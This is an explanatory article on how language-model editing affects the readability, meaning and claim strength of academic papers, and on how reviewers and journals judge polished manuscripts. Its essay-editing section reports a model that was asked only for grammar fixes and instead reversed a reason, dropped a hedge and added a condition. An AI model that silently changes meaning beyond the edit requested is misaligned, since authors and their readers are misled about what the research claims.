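A higher Flesch Reading Ease score means an easier text. Plain English scores about 60 to 70, and text that scores below 30 usually suits university graduates. Other formulas, such as the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, use much the same measurements but estimate the years of schooling a reader needs, so a higher number means a harder text.

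Here is a sentence that an author of the imaginary reminder trial might have written in a second language, with two possible revisions.

| Version | Sentence | Words | Syllables | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draft | The patients which got a text message have missed less visits than the patients which did not get it. | 19 | 23 | 85 |
| Polished | Patients who received reminders by text message missed fewer appointments than those who did not. | 15 | 23 | 62 |
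| Inflated | Recipients of automated text message notifications demonstrated significantly improved appointment adherence. | 11 | 34 | −66 |

The draft's score is 206.835 − 1.015 × 19 − 84.6 × 23/19, or 85.1. The polished version's is 206.835 − 1.015 × 15 − 84.6 × 23/15, or 61.9. The polished sentence is shorter and grammatical, and most readers would call it clearer, but it scores 23 points lower. Both sentences have 23 syllables, but the polished one has fewer words because small ones like "the", "have" and "it" were dropped, so its average word is longer.

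The inflated sentence scores even lower, and here the low score is deserved. It also adds a new claim, because "significantly" implies a statistical test. The formula does not detect this, and it would give the draft the same score if someone shuffled its words into nonsense.

Scores for single sentences vary much more than scores for whole passages, and the usual advice is to apply these formulas only to texts of at least 100 words. But the same arithmetic applies to longer texts and explains much of an apparent conflict in the research.

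### Clearer to readers, harder by formula

Thomas Walther and Marie Dutordoir analysed 41,489 articles from 34 finance journals for *Certainly! Generative AI and its Impact on Academic Writing (in Finance)* (2025). They found that readability declined after ChatGPT's release while words typical of language models became more common. According to LeCompte's *LLMs Making Finance Articles Less Readable?*, the articles date from January 2000 to April 2025, with 8,496 of them from after the release, and the researchers measured readability with the Flesch–Kincaid grade level and a similar formula, the Gunning Fog index.

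A study of a wider range of subjects found the same trend. Alsudais (2025), in *Exploring the Change in Scientific Readability Following the Release of ChatGPT*, scored arXiv abstracts from 2010 to June 2024. The average Flesch score had been falling every year, and it fell faster in 2023 and 2024. In computer science it went from 27.8 in 2022 to 23.8 in the first months of 2024. (The formula in the paper has 85.6 where it should have 84.6, apparently a misprint.)

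The drop is easy to detect across tens of thousands of abstracts but small in any one of them. If sentence length stays the same, a four-point drop in a 160-word abstract means about eight extra syllables, which few readers would notice.

Alsudais also compared abstracts that contained at least one of four words popular with language models ("pivotal", "intricate", "realm" and "showcasing") with abstracts that contained none. In 2023 the abstracts with these words scored 19.9 and those without scored 27.8. The words themselves can't explain the gap, since replacing a one-syllable word with "intricate" lowers a 160-word abstract's score by only about one point. Differences in subject may explain some of it, because computer scientists adopted these models early and their abstracts already scored lower than those in mathematics.

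A fairer test compares two versions of the same abstract. Alsudais drew three samples of 380 papers that authors posted in 2022 and updated after ChatGPT's release. Average Flesch scores fell by 7%, 3% and 3% between versions. In three samples of papers posted in 2021 and updated in 2022, they fell by 0.2%, 2% and 3%. Only the first of the six samples shows a clear change, so the evidence that the models caused the decline is suggestive at best. *Making Sense and Transparency in Financial Literature* reports that writing in the top finance journals was also getting harder to read before ChatGPT.

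Miletić and Falk's study found that expert readers judged paragraphs edited by language models clearer than the originals, even though the edited versions had longer and more complex words, which lower a Flesch readability score. Every readability formula treats longer words as harder, but they may not bother a specialist who sees them daily. The formulas also don't measure corrections to grammar and word order, which help readers.

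In Tech & Learning's *Academics Use AI To Write Papers Too, Says New Research*, Walther says that the decline comes mainly from more complex words, most of which are unnecessary because they don't make the papers more precise. That seems right for many of these words. In Miletić and Falk's collection of real papers, "utilize" became more common after ChatGPT's release while "use" declined, a change that doesn't help readers. An author can accept a model's grammar corrections and reject its word choices, though this takes some confidence in one's own English.

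A readability score is useful for comparing a passage with its polished version. If the score falls by 20 points after polishing, the author should look for inflated words. But the score is a poor target, because the easiest way to raise it is to split sentences, and that can remove words like "because" that connect the steps of an argument.

### Authors writing in a second language

*Bridging Language Barriers* (Dalaman, Kalay and Kettlewell, 2025) cites one finding that researchers who aren't native English speakers take 51% longer to write a paper, and another that good language editing improves how readers judge the research.

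Their own study covers 1,250,890 arXiv abstracts from January 2018 to November 2024. They used GPT-4o to guess from each author's name whether the author was a native English speaker, then sorted the papers into three groups. To estimate the effect of language models, they extended each group's pre-ChatGPT trend and compared this forecast with the actual abstracts. The table shows the average gap over the last five weeks of data.

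| Authors | Abstracts | Change in word variety | Change in grade level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All non-native | 817,580 | +0.017 | +0.88 |
| Mixed | 370,877 | +0.012 | +0.63 |
| All native | 62,433 | +0.005 | +0.56 |

Word variety is the number of distinct words divided by the total. The gain amounts to two or three more distinct words per abstract for non-native authors and could be zero for native authors. Before ChatGPT, non-native authors had the least varied vocabulary of the three groups, and by November 2024 they had the most varied. Grade level, calculated here from word and sentence length, rose in all three groups, most among non-native authors.

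Names are a rough guide to first language. When Dalaman and colleagues checked 100 of the name-based guesses against the country of each author's first degree, 11 were wrong. Random errors of this kind would make the groups look more alike, so the real differences may be larger. More seriously, nobody knows which of these authors used a model. The timing is consistent with model use, and a test that set ChatGPT's release a year earlier found no comparable jump, but the evidence is still indirect.

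It is also unclear whether the change is an improvement. Dalaman and colleagues describe it as greater "sophistication", though they concede that more complex abstracts may be less accessible to outsiders. Walther, looking at a similar change in finance, calls it a loss. None of these researchers asked anyone to read the papers. The studies of vocabulary don't fully agree either. Miletić and Falk found that edited paragraphs tended to have less varied wording than the originals, but they measured variety differently from Dalaman and colleagues, whose measure also depends on the length of the text.

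In the finance study, the drop in readability was concentrated among authors from non-English-speaking countries and in lower-ranked journals. Walther reports no change in the top journals. Native speakers seemed to be using models too, but without the same drop. Walther suggests that a native speaker can tell when a suggestion is wrong and fix it, while another author may accept it because it sounds like good English. Nobody tested this explanation, and the same pattern could come from better copy-editing at the top journals or from native speakers asking for lighter edits.

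If Walther is right, second-language authors need a way to judge suggestions without relying on their ear for English. They can ask the model to define any unfamiliar word it has added and offer a plainer one, or to explain in their first language how the old and new sentences differ in meaning. The model can get that explanation wrong too, but authors can check it in a language they know well.

### Translating a draft

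None of these studies separated translation from polishing, so it is hard to say how often a model makes mistakes when translating a draft from the author's own language. Some errors are predictable, though, because languages differ in what a sentence must specify.

Chinese verbs have no tense, so a model translating a Chinese sentence into English has to choose one. It might write "reminders reduced missed appointments", which reports a trial, or "reminders reduce missed appointments", which states a general law. German *können* covers both "can" and "may", so a cautious German sentence might become "reminders can reduce missed appointments", which many readers would take as an established fact.

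A common way to check a translated paper is to have a model translate the English back into the original language. This catches missing sentences and wrong numbers but misses changes in certainty and tense. Both "can" and "may" go back into German as *können*, for example, and tense disappears in Chinese. It's better to compare the two versions side by side and check, for each claim, whether the English refers to this study or to the world in general, and how certain it sounds. Pasting in a short list of the field's technical terms and their English equivalents with the draft also helps keep the model from using several names for the same thing.

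### An experiment with 100 essay writers

The most detailed evidence of harm comes from essays. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues first asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 people to write without a model and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked.

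About half of the second group, 28 people, didn't use the model or used it only lightly, for instance to look things up or get advice. The others, the heavy users, had it generate much of their text. GPT-4o then classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher in relative terms among heavy users than in the group without a model. For example, if 30% of the essays written without a model had been neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would have been.

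Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice. But they were about as satisfied with the result as people who wrote without a model, and reported just as much struggle. Light users resembled the group without a model on all these measures.

Random assignment doesn't protect the main comparison, because people chose how heavily to use the model. Someone with no firm view on money and happiness might both use it more and write a neutral essay. Comparing all 55 people in one group with all 45 in the other would have avoided this problem. Heavy use also meant having the model draft text, so the trial gives little information about someone who asks only for corrections.

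### Human and machine revisions of the same essays

The *Back to the Future* example came from the second experiment, which is about editing. An expert had commented on each of the 86 student essays on self-driving cars, and the students had then revised them. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts, with and without the comments, to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and compared the models' revisions with the students'.

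The researchers measured changes in content with software that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content are close together. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in various directions, and the models' revisions moved them further. When asked for a general revision, the models also cut pronouns by 40–60% and used 57–90% more adjectives, while students' revisions typically changed any part of speech by less than 5%.

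Some of this distance must come from style, because replacing "I" and an anecdote with formal prose moves a text away from the original even if the argument survives. The students' revisions are also a debatable standard. Revising is tedious, and that may be why they changed little.

The examples are more convincing than the distances. One student had concluded that because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Asked to revise the essay for grammar, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion, which the reason now contradicts. The model also dropped "perhaps" and added a condition about implementing the cars efficiently. The new sentence is good English, so a proofreader checking only the language would find no mistakes.

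The researchers chose that example, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Their main result, that even grammar edits shift the meaning, needs two qualifications. When the models received only the essay and a request to revise the grammar, the shifts were small, between 0.010 and 0.013 on one scale. When they also received the expert's comments, Gemini's shift rose to 0.033 and GPT-5 mini's to 0.042. But those comments discussed claims, evidence and reasoning, so it isn't surprising that the models tried to fix the argument as well as the grammar.

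The "minimal" edits have a similar problem, because their prompt was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count". On another scale, and without the comments in the prompt, GPT-5 mini's grammar edits moved the essays by 0.051 and its "minimal" edits by 0.240. The narrow request for grammar edits, with nothing else attached, kept most of the text in place, so authors should probably leave a reviewer's comments out of such a request.

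### From essays to research papers

An opinion essay and a research paper lose different things in editing. Part of what Abdulhai and colleagues measured was the removal of anecdotes and personal voice, which matter in an essay about happiness but appear in few papers. An author can also check an edited sentence in a paper against a table, whereas nobody can look up whether a student really thought that perhaps America was not ready. The essays' drift towards neutrality has no clear counterpart in a results section.

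Small words matter more in a paper than in an essay. Removing "perhaps" makes an essay a little blunter, but in a paper it can turn a possibility into a finding. Tests by Jha and colleagues and by Liao and colleagues showed that models change the strength of claims in research paragraphs, and that the wording of the request affects how often. Newer and larger models than the three in the essay study may follow narrow instructions more faithfully. The essay study shows that an editing model can reverse a reason without introducing a grammatical error, but not how often this would happen in a methods section.

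### Requests that keep the changes small

*Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026), a study of software that predicts which papers conferences will accept, used edits meant to change only a paper's presentation. Its rules are a good starting point for authors. The model returns only the paragraphs it has changed, and a second model compares each one with the original. An edit fails if it adds, removes or changes a hedge, presents an aim as an achievement, adds or removes a claim of novelty, alters a number or citation, or moves material between paragraphs.

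*The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, recommends a format that makes the edits visible. The model quotes the original words, gives its suggestion and explains the reason. As with quotations from a cited source, the author can then search for the quoted words. A request that combines the two might read:

> Correct the grammar of this paragraph and make unclear sentences clearer. Keep every claim at the same strength and scope. Do not add, remove or change any number, citation, hedge, reason or technical term. Prefer the plainer word. List each change as original words, suggested words and reason, and leave all other sentences alone. If you can't tell what a sentence means, ask me.

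The last instruction is for sentences that are ambiguous rather than ungrammatical. If a model can't tell whether "it" refers to the reminder or the clinic, any correction will be a guess, and a fluent guess hides the ambiguity from the author.

### Why single edits are easier to judge

A list of separate edits takes longer to review than a clean new paragraph, but there is evidence that it makes changes of meaning easier to catch. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, took 80 short passages and changed one qualifier in each. In a passage about a mineral, for example, "roughly 1.5 percent water" became "exactly 1.5 percent". Four language models then judged whether each new passage kept its original meaning.

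In one version of the test, the rest of the passage stayed the same. In another, a model had reworded all the other sentences but kept the altered one word for word. A third used the same reworded passages and added a checklist telling the judges to look for changes in facts, qualifications, negation, possibility, frequency, scope and cause. The table shows how often each model wrongly approved the altered passage.

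| Judge | Only the qualifier changed | Everything else reworded too | Reworded, with checklist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

DeepSeek rejected an edit from "often" to "always" when it was the only change. When the same edit appeared inside a reworded passage, DeepSeek noticed it but approved it as a "minor" shift.

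The judges were fairly small models and the passages didn't come from research papers, so the percentages may not carry over. In 20 of the 24 rewrites that Kaliutau examined, the rewording may have shifted the meaning in some other way as well. The checklist may also cause false alarms, since GLM with the checklist rejected 8 of 77 passages in which only a heading had changed. Nobody ran the test with human readers, but it would be surprising if they found a swapped qualifier easier to spot in a fully reworded page than in a single marked edit. An author who uses a model as a second checker should give it the pairs and the checklist, not two whole documents.

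### Going through the suggestions

For a few sentences from the reminder trial, a model's list might look like this:

| Original words | Suggested words | Model's reason | Author's decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| missed less appointments | missed fewer appointments | Grammar | Accept |
| could help some patients | helps patients | Conciseness | Reject; the trial didn't test this |
| usual care | standard treatment | Variety | Reject; the paper defines "usual care" |
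| replied to the most messages | responded to most messages | Formality | Reject; "the most" compares groups, and "most" means over half |
| the trial which we did it in 2025 | our 2025 trial | Conciseness | Accept |

The reasons don't help an author tell the good suggestions from the bad. "Conciseness" is true of both the second and the last, but one of them removes two limits on a claim. An author who reads only the reasons will accept all five. It is more useful to ask whether the original words could be true in a situation where the new ones would be false. For example, if "usual care" at this clinic meant a phone call, "standard treatment" could easily be wrong.

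If the model returns a rewritten paragraph, a word processor's comparison function can show each change. When the comparison marks almost everything as changed, it's quicker to discard the result and ask again with a shorter passage. After several rounds of editing, the author should compare the latest version with both the previous one and the original draft, because the meaning of a claim can shift a little each time without any single change looking wrong.

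Accepting some of the model's edits and rejecting others can leave a paragraph uneven, with one formal sentence among plain ones or two sentences in a row that start the same way. The author should reread the paragraph and fix these places by hand. Sending it back to the model to polish would mean checking every sentence again.

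## Judging a polished manuscript

An author can compare each edited sentence with the original, but a reviewer or editor sees only the finished paper. Many reviewers have therefore let the quality of the writing shape their first impression of the research, a habit that used to have some justification but now has much less.

### Why good prose was a sign of careful work

Before language models, clear and precise prose took days of work or a paid editor. It also came more easily to people who understood their own work, since it's hard to explain a result clearly while confused about it. A careless team could have produced a beautifully written paper, but the effort was rarely worthwhile. So good writing gave a reviewer some information about things that were harder to see, such as whether the team had thought through its analysis.

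Polished prose was never a very reliable sign of good research, and judging papers by it was unfair to authors writing in a second language. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite preliminary evidence from an experiment on abstracts, in which human reviewers gave lower ratings to the same content when the English sounded less native. They also cite a study of the medical journal *Stroke*, where submissions from non-English-speaking countries received lower priority scores and were accepted less often, even after adjustment for other differences.

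### Two million preprints

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, tested whether prose still works as a sign of quality. This *Science* study is the source for the rise in output that Requarth cites. It covers 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities).

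The researchers inferred who had used a language model from the word frequencies in abstracts, much as Liang and colleagues did. For their sample of machine text, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023. They counted an author as an adopter from the first paper whose abstract crossed a threshold. They followed 168,553 authors from January 2022 to July 2024 and compared each adopter's output, before and after adoption, with that of similar authors who hadn't adopted. They left out the core AI fields, where the number of papers was growing quickly anyway.

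The table shows the estimated rise in papers posted per month. Kusumegi and colleagues guessed authors' backgrounds from their names and institutions.

| Archive | All adopters | Asian names, institutions in Asia | Caucasian names, institutions in English-speaking countries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| arXiv | 36.2% | 37.7% | 23.7% |
| bioRxiv | 52.9% | 89.3% | 40.0% |
| SSRN | 59.8% | 88.9% | 46.2% |

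The gains were largest where writing in English probably takes the most effort, which fits the idea that models save time on language. The arXiv results fit this idea less well, since authors with East Asian names gained 43.0% overall, more than the 37.7% for authors with Asian names working in Asia.

### The reversal

Kusumegi and colleagues examined whether the complexity of the writing in preprints posted since the start of 2023 was related to their publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. They measured complexity by reversing the sign of the Flesch score, so longer sentences and longer words count as more complex.

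More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of language model use, but with a lower chance among assisted papers, which were more complex on average. This reversal appeared in all three archives, and also when the researchers replaced the Flesch score with syllables per word, the share of clauses built on "-ing" verbs, or the amount of promotional language. Adjusting for the month of posting and the field made little difference.

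Preprints are an awkward test because some had been online for 18 months by the cut-off and others for only a few weeks. ICLR 2024 judged every paper in the same round and released the reviews of rejected papers too. The researchers repeated the analysis on all 7,243 submissions to the conference, using the scores in about 28,000 referee reports, and found the same reversal.

Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex machine-written language often disguises weak research. Mathijs de Vaan, one of the researchers, says in AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) that evaluators have more articles to assess and that some of the weaker ones "look really good on the outside".

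This reading is reasonable, but at least two others are possible. In 2023 and early 2024, many reviewers had learned to recognise ChatGPT's style and may have marked papers down for the style itself. The ICLR scores don't rule this out, because the same kind of reviewer gave them. Complex prose may also be a sign that an author left more of the text to the model. An author who accepted every inflated word may have been equally relaxed about the analysis, in which case complex prose in an assisted paper would still be a sign of carelessness.

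The finding is about complexity within each group. It doesn't show that assisted papers are worse on average, and it is very little help in judging a single manuscript. An editor who rejected papers for long words would mostly add a new bias to the old one.

### What the authors of the study concede

The study can't show that adopting a language model caused the rise in output. Kusumegi and colleagues list several reasons:

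- People chose whether to adopt, and those who did may have been more ambitious or about to enter a busy period.
- An author who posts ten papers gives the detector ten chances to find a model's traces, while an author who posts one gives it a single chance. So a productive spell can look like adoption.
- The detector read only abstracts. It can't tell which co-author used the model, and it almost certainly misses people who edited the model's text heavily.
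- The data end before the arrival of reasoning models and of systems that search the literature at length.

The age of the data may matter most for a reviewer today. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 89% of biomedical papers had some help from a language model by December 2025, so unassisted papers are becoming a small and unusual group. A comparison of assisted and unassisted papers was informative in 2023 but would be much harder to interpret now.

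Publication is also only a proxy for quality. Journals reject sound papers for being unsurprising, and researchers sometimes leave good work as a preprint.

### Longer and broader reference lists

A wide-ranging reference list used to suggest wide reading, much as good prose suggested care. Kusumegi and colleagues studied this too, using records of 246 million views and downloads of arXiv papers. They compared how reading changed among people arriving from Bing and people arriving from Google after February 2023, when Microsoft added a GPT-4 chatbot to Bing.

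Visitors from Bing opened books at a 26.3% higher rate. The papers they opened were 0.18 years more recent at the median and had fewer citations. After adopting language models, authors also cited 11.9% more books, and their references were 0.379 years more recent and no more highly cited than before. The increase in books was 14.1% on arXiv and 7.8% on bioRxiv, but on SSRN it was small enough to be due to chance.

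The researchers see this as good news, because many people had worried that models would send everyone to the same famous papers. It probably does help people discover papers. But a varied reference list is now easier to produce, and it doesn't show a reviewer that the authors read what they cite.

### Published papers in health informatics

Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026) give a more favourable picture in *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*. They sorted 69,209 health informatics papers listed in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, into papers from before ChatGPT, later papers with clear signs of language model use, and later papers without them. For the sorting, they used a classifier trained to tell original abstracts from versions rewritten by a model.

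Each assisted paper covered fewer topics and stayed closer to the typical language of those topics. Their reference lists were longer and drew on a wider range of subjects, in line with Kusumegi and colleagues' findings. More of their first authors worked outside English-speaking countries. The assisted papers had fewer citations in total, but they were also newer, and Feng and colleagues found no consistent difference when they counted citations within a fixed period after publication.

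The two studies don't really contradict each other. Feng and colleagues looked only at published papers, so their data leave out any weak assisted manuscripts that reviewers rejected. Kusumegi and colleagues' preprints include both accepted and rejected manuscripts. Feng and colleagues also set a strict threshold for calling a paper assisted, which avoids false alarms but leaves many lightly assisted papers in the comparison group. That would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

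Greater focus is also ambiguous. A paper close to the usual language of its field may have a clear position there or may be hard to tell from similar papers, as Feng and colleagues point out. Extra references can be decorative. Feng and colleagues say that none of these patterns proves better or worse science, and citations over two years are a poor measure of scientific quality. Still, if assisted writing usually concealed bad research, the citations would probably have shown some sign of it.

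### Whether AI reviewers see past the style

The evidence is mixed on whether a model is less swayed by prose than a tired human reviewer. Six AI reviewers tested by Macharla Vasu and colleagues favored confident wording over cautious wording of the same content, but models in another test rewarded the addition of specific limits.

The same experiment also tested whether the AI reviewers favoured native-sounding English, and it found no clear bias. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each of the 504 papers in two further versions, both in correct, professional English. One had the wider vocabulary and more varied sentences typical of native speakers, and the other had a narrower range. The native-sounding version won between 0.9 and 1.3 times as often as the other, and none of the differences was clearly more than chance. All six reviewers also favoured a confident paper in less native English over a hesitant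 one in more native English, four of them by a clear margin.

To check that the test could detect a bias, the researchers told three of the reviewers to give weight to linguistic style. The native-sounding versions then won 2.2 to 6.8 times as often. So an AI reviewer may be fairer to second-language authors than the human reviewers of abstracts were, if it isn't asked to judge style. But the rewrites contained no grammatical errors, unlike many real drafts.

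All six reviewers scored the cautious versions lower than the original papers, but only two scored the confident versions clearly higher. An AI reviewer is therefore more likely to undervalue a hesitant paper than to overvalue a bold one. The scores also depend heavily on the model. On a ten-point scale, the confident versions averaged 3.6 from GPT-5.5 and 8.0 from Qwen3 VL. Scores from repeated reviews of the same paper typically varied by half a point for most models and by 1.2 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

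Given one accepted and one rejected ICLR paper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would score the accepted one higher about 71% of the time. King and Worthington (2026) make a much stronger claim for AI reviewing in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. They compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid human experts, which editors and authors had judged unusually good, and the AI reviews did better on every measure they could construct.

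These findings are compatible, because a review can be thorough and well argued and still change with the wording of the paper. Other comparisons of human and AI reviews are less one-sided. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles at *BMJ Open* in which human reports raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT's, and a study of 40 cardiology manuscripts in which two editors rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

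Reviewers' use of AI in practice may produce worse reviews than a carefully built system can. The Brighter Side's *AI is flooding peer review* describes an analysis by editors of the journal *Organization Science*. Reviews with heavy signs of AI said more about theory and less about data, and they varied less. Human reviews correlated with the editors' decisions, but the AI-heavy ones didn't. This is an observational result from one journal, and reviewers who let AI write their reports may have been less engaged to begin with. Still, a review that neglects the data is particularly unhelpful when the manuscript's prose is already good.

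### The argument over cost

Holden Thorp, editor-in-chief of *Science*, argues in *AI in scientific publishing: Slower, worse, and more expensive* (2026) that AI is making journals' work harder. Submissions to *Science* are rising, and more of them contain errors made by AI, such as invented references. Software can flag some of these errors, but a person has to interpret each report, write to the authors and decide what to do. Thorp expects the errors to persist as long as researchers use language models, because the models link words by probability and don't reason towards the truth.

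Thorp isn't against the tools themselves. Phelan (2026) notes in *First Editorial of 2026* that *Science* works with DataSeer to check whether authors share their data and code. In a personal blog post, *Hating and loving AI in 2026*, Thorp says such tools improve the journal's papers but complains that they "are not saving money", since the journal has to license the software and pay people to deal with what it finds.

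Zhao Bin of Fudan University in Shanghai wrote a ten-point reply, which Huxiu published with a translation of the editorial as *AI在科学出版中并非更慢更差更贵* (2026). Zhao's best point is that Thorp counts the extra work for publishers but leaves out the labour that AI saves elsewhere in research, for instance in drug discovery. Zhao also objects that the editorial gives no figures for error rates, rejections or editors' time, and that it treats the faults of an early technology as permanent. Zhao blames most of the weak papers on the pressure to publish, since researchers faked data and padded their publication lists long before ChatGPT.

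Zhao is right that the claim about permanent errors is too strong. Thorp's reason, that models only connect words by probability, fits poorly with systems that now search, run code and prove theorems. But fewer errors per paper doesn't necessarily mean less work for a journal. If the share of papers with a serious error halves while submissions triple, editors receive 50% more such papers.

Zhao also argues that editors can't rely on software because nobody can reliably detect AI-written text, and mentions that OpenAI withdrew its own detector in 2023. This objection doesn't apply to the tools in Thorp's editorial, which check for fake references and nonsensical phrases, a much easier task.

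The disagreement is partly about whose time counts. A researcher saves days of writing, while an unpaid reviewer spends an extra evening finding out that the analysis doesn't support the conclusion. Thorp and Zhao could both be right, and science as a whole could still benefit. Neither gives figures. According to *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心, submissions to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a journal run by volunteers, tripled in a year, and those by single authors rose thirteenfold. Its editors rejected about 6% of papers without review in 2023 and now reject about 53%. The journal has since limited how many papers each author may submit.

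### Asking authors about their own papers

TMLR also tried the most direct way to find out whether polished papers had careful authors. Nihar Shah, one of its editors-in-chief, was on duty for two weeks in August 2026 and picked ten papers that were heading for rejection without review. Instead of rejecting them at once, Shah invited the authors to a conversation about their work. 机器之心 reports what happened:

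| Outcome | Papers |
| --- | --- |
| Author withdrew the paper | 1 |
| Author said there was no time for a call | 1 |
| Author agreed to a call but didn't appear | 1 |
| Author couldn't answer basic questions | 3 |
| Author explained the main idea but struggled with technical details | 3 |
| Author answered everything | 1 |

The basic questions covered topics such as the problem the paper addressed, what its notation meant and what results it claimed. Two of the three authors who failed them seemed to barely understand their papers. The third couldn't find where the text supported several key results in the abstract. All three had submitted alone.

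Two authors who couldn't answer during the call sent written answers afterwards. Pangram, a tool that estimates how much of a text is AI-generated, rated both 100% AI. Another author, explaining an analysis, described p-hacking in full without realizing it. P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result.

The author who answered everything had made a serious mistake in one of the paper's main conclusions and admitted it when Shah pointed it out. TMLR rejected the paper but allowed a corrected version, while it rejected the other nine outright. Authors who understand their work can still be wrong, but they can at least fix the error.

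Shah chose the papers informally, and all of them were already in trouble, so the results don't show how many submissions have authors like these. Nobody asked authors with accepted papers the same questions, and some of them might also struggle to answer questions about a section a colleague wrote. Shah wasn't looking for AI use as such, and had used a language model to help read the papers. The eight papers took 20 to 25 hours, so no journal could do this for every submission.

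### From a conversation to an exam

TMLR's *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026) announces that the journal will put such questions to some authors from January 2027. These authors will have to take an automated exam called greCAPTCHA before their papers go to reviewers. The exam will replace most of the time an editor would spend questioning them.

Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues (2026), in *greCAPTCHA*, describe how it works. Authors upload the paper and state what they contributed. A model then writes questions about those parts, and authors answer under supervision. The questions are of four kinds:

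- Choosing which of several versions of a reported fact matches the paper.
- Explaining a decision that the paper doesn't justify.
- Explaining a concept that the paper takes for granted.
- Naming a realistic condition in which the method or finding would fail.

The researchers tried the exam on 31 people, mostly PhD students in Pittsburgh. Each answered eight questions in 15 minutes about one of their own papers and eight about a paper they had received a day earlier. A randomly chosen score on a person's own paper would be higher than a randomly chosen score on an unfamiliar paper 90% of the time. People did not do detectably better on unfamiliar papers from their own field than on papers from other fields, so the exam doesn't just test general expertise.

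机器之心 also reports that the multiple-choice questions barely distinguished authors from others, because people could search the PDF for the answers. Without those questions, the 90% figure rose to 93%. One participant had an AI explain the unfamiliar paper from beginning to end beforehand and still scored 1.3 on it, compared with 51 on their own paper.

The score of 51 is not high for an author. Participants complained that the grader was rigid and that it was unclear how much detail was required, and one objected that the marking scheme contradicted their answer about something they had designed. 机器之心 reported an error rate of about 20% at best, which could mean failing one real author in five.

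With an error rate like that, it matters a lot whom editors examine. Suppose that 10 of 100 authors don't understand their papers, and that the exam catches 80% of them and wrongly fails 20% of the others. Examining all 100 would fail 8 people correctly and 18 wrongly. If editors first narrowed the group to 20 authors, including all 10 who don't understand their papers, the exam would still fail 8 correctly but only 2 wrongly.

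Payan and colleagues say that a poor result should never establish misconduct by itself. A good result shows only that an author could have checked the work, not that the author did. The study also compared authors with people who had little reason to prepare, whereas someone determined to publish could spend a week studying an AI-written paper. Shah co-wrote the study and is an editor of the journal that will use the exam, so an independent evaluation would be welcome.

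### Why detecting AI is the wrong test

A reviewer who suspects machine writing can't prove it with a detector. 机器之心 reports that when the organisers of the AI conference NeurIPS changed the size of the passages that the detector Pangram examined, the share of papers in one track that scored at least 90% AI fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. In *desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity*, a post about the language-technology journal TACL, Reiter (2026) says that people there check every suspected case by hand, and calls it bad practice to reject a paper on a detector's score alone.

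Even a perfect AI detector would be of limited use in judging a manuscript. In *LLMs and the work of science*, Bresnahan (2026) writes that a model's involvement "tells me very little, by itself" about whether research is good. It is more useful to know what the researchers tested, whether the evidence supports the conclusions, whether others can reproduce the work, and whether the authors understand and accept responsibility for it.

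Reviewers also have a practical reason to focus on evidence. An editor may not be able to act on a suspicion about who wrote a sentence, but a conclusion without evidence is an ordinary reason to reject a paper. *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They're Bad* (Munger, 2026) describes three recent review requests for papers that seemed largely machine-written and had missing or incomplete statements about AI use. In each case, the journal's editors declined to act on the concern.

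### What to inspect instead of the prose

Any replacement for prose as a sign of quality can also become unreliable. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) argues that no small, fixed set of signals separates good science from bad. Once journals reward a signal, authors learn to display it, often neglecting things nobody rewards, such as better theory. Models make this easier because authors can use them to imitate the phrases of careful papers with no effort.

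So a reviewer should look for things that are hard to supply without having done the research, and vary the checks from paper to paper. These are reasonable places to start:

1. Read the main claim in the abstract, then go straight to the table or figure that should support it, before the discussion has explained what to see there.
2. Follow the numbers from one stage to the next. Count the participants at each step and recalculate a percentage or two.
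3. Open the two or three cited works on which the case for the paper depends.
4. Compare the main outcome with the study's public registration, if it has one.
5. Open the data and code, even if there is time only to confirm that the files exist and match the methods.
6. Ask about a small decision that the paper doesn't explain.

For a well-written report of the imaginary reminder trial, this might produce the following:

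| In the manuscript | What the reviewer inspects | What turns up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "We invited 640 patients and randomly assigned 588." | The reasons for leaving out 52 people | 31 had no mobile phone; the paper doesn't mention the other 21 |
| "Text-message reminders are effective at clinics (Study A)." | Study A | It tested reminders at three hospitals |
| "Our main outcome was missed appointments over the whole trial." | The trial's registration | It names the first appointment as the main outcome |
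| "Data and code are publicly available." | The link | It opens an empty folder |
| "Reminders went out 48 hours before each appointment." | The reason for choosing 48 hours | None given; ask the authors |

None of these problems would be visible in the prose, and none proves misconduct. The researchers may have had a good reason for changing the main outcome, and someone may have forgotten to upload the files. A language model could have found most of these problems, so an editor could reasonably have one check the numbers and references first, as long as a person reviews whatever it flags.

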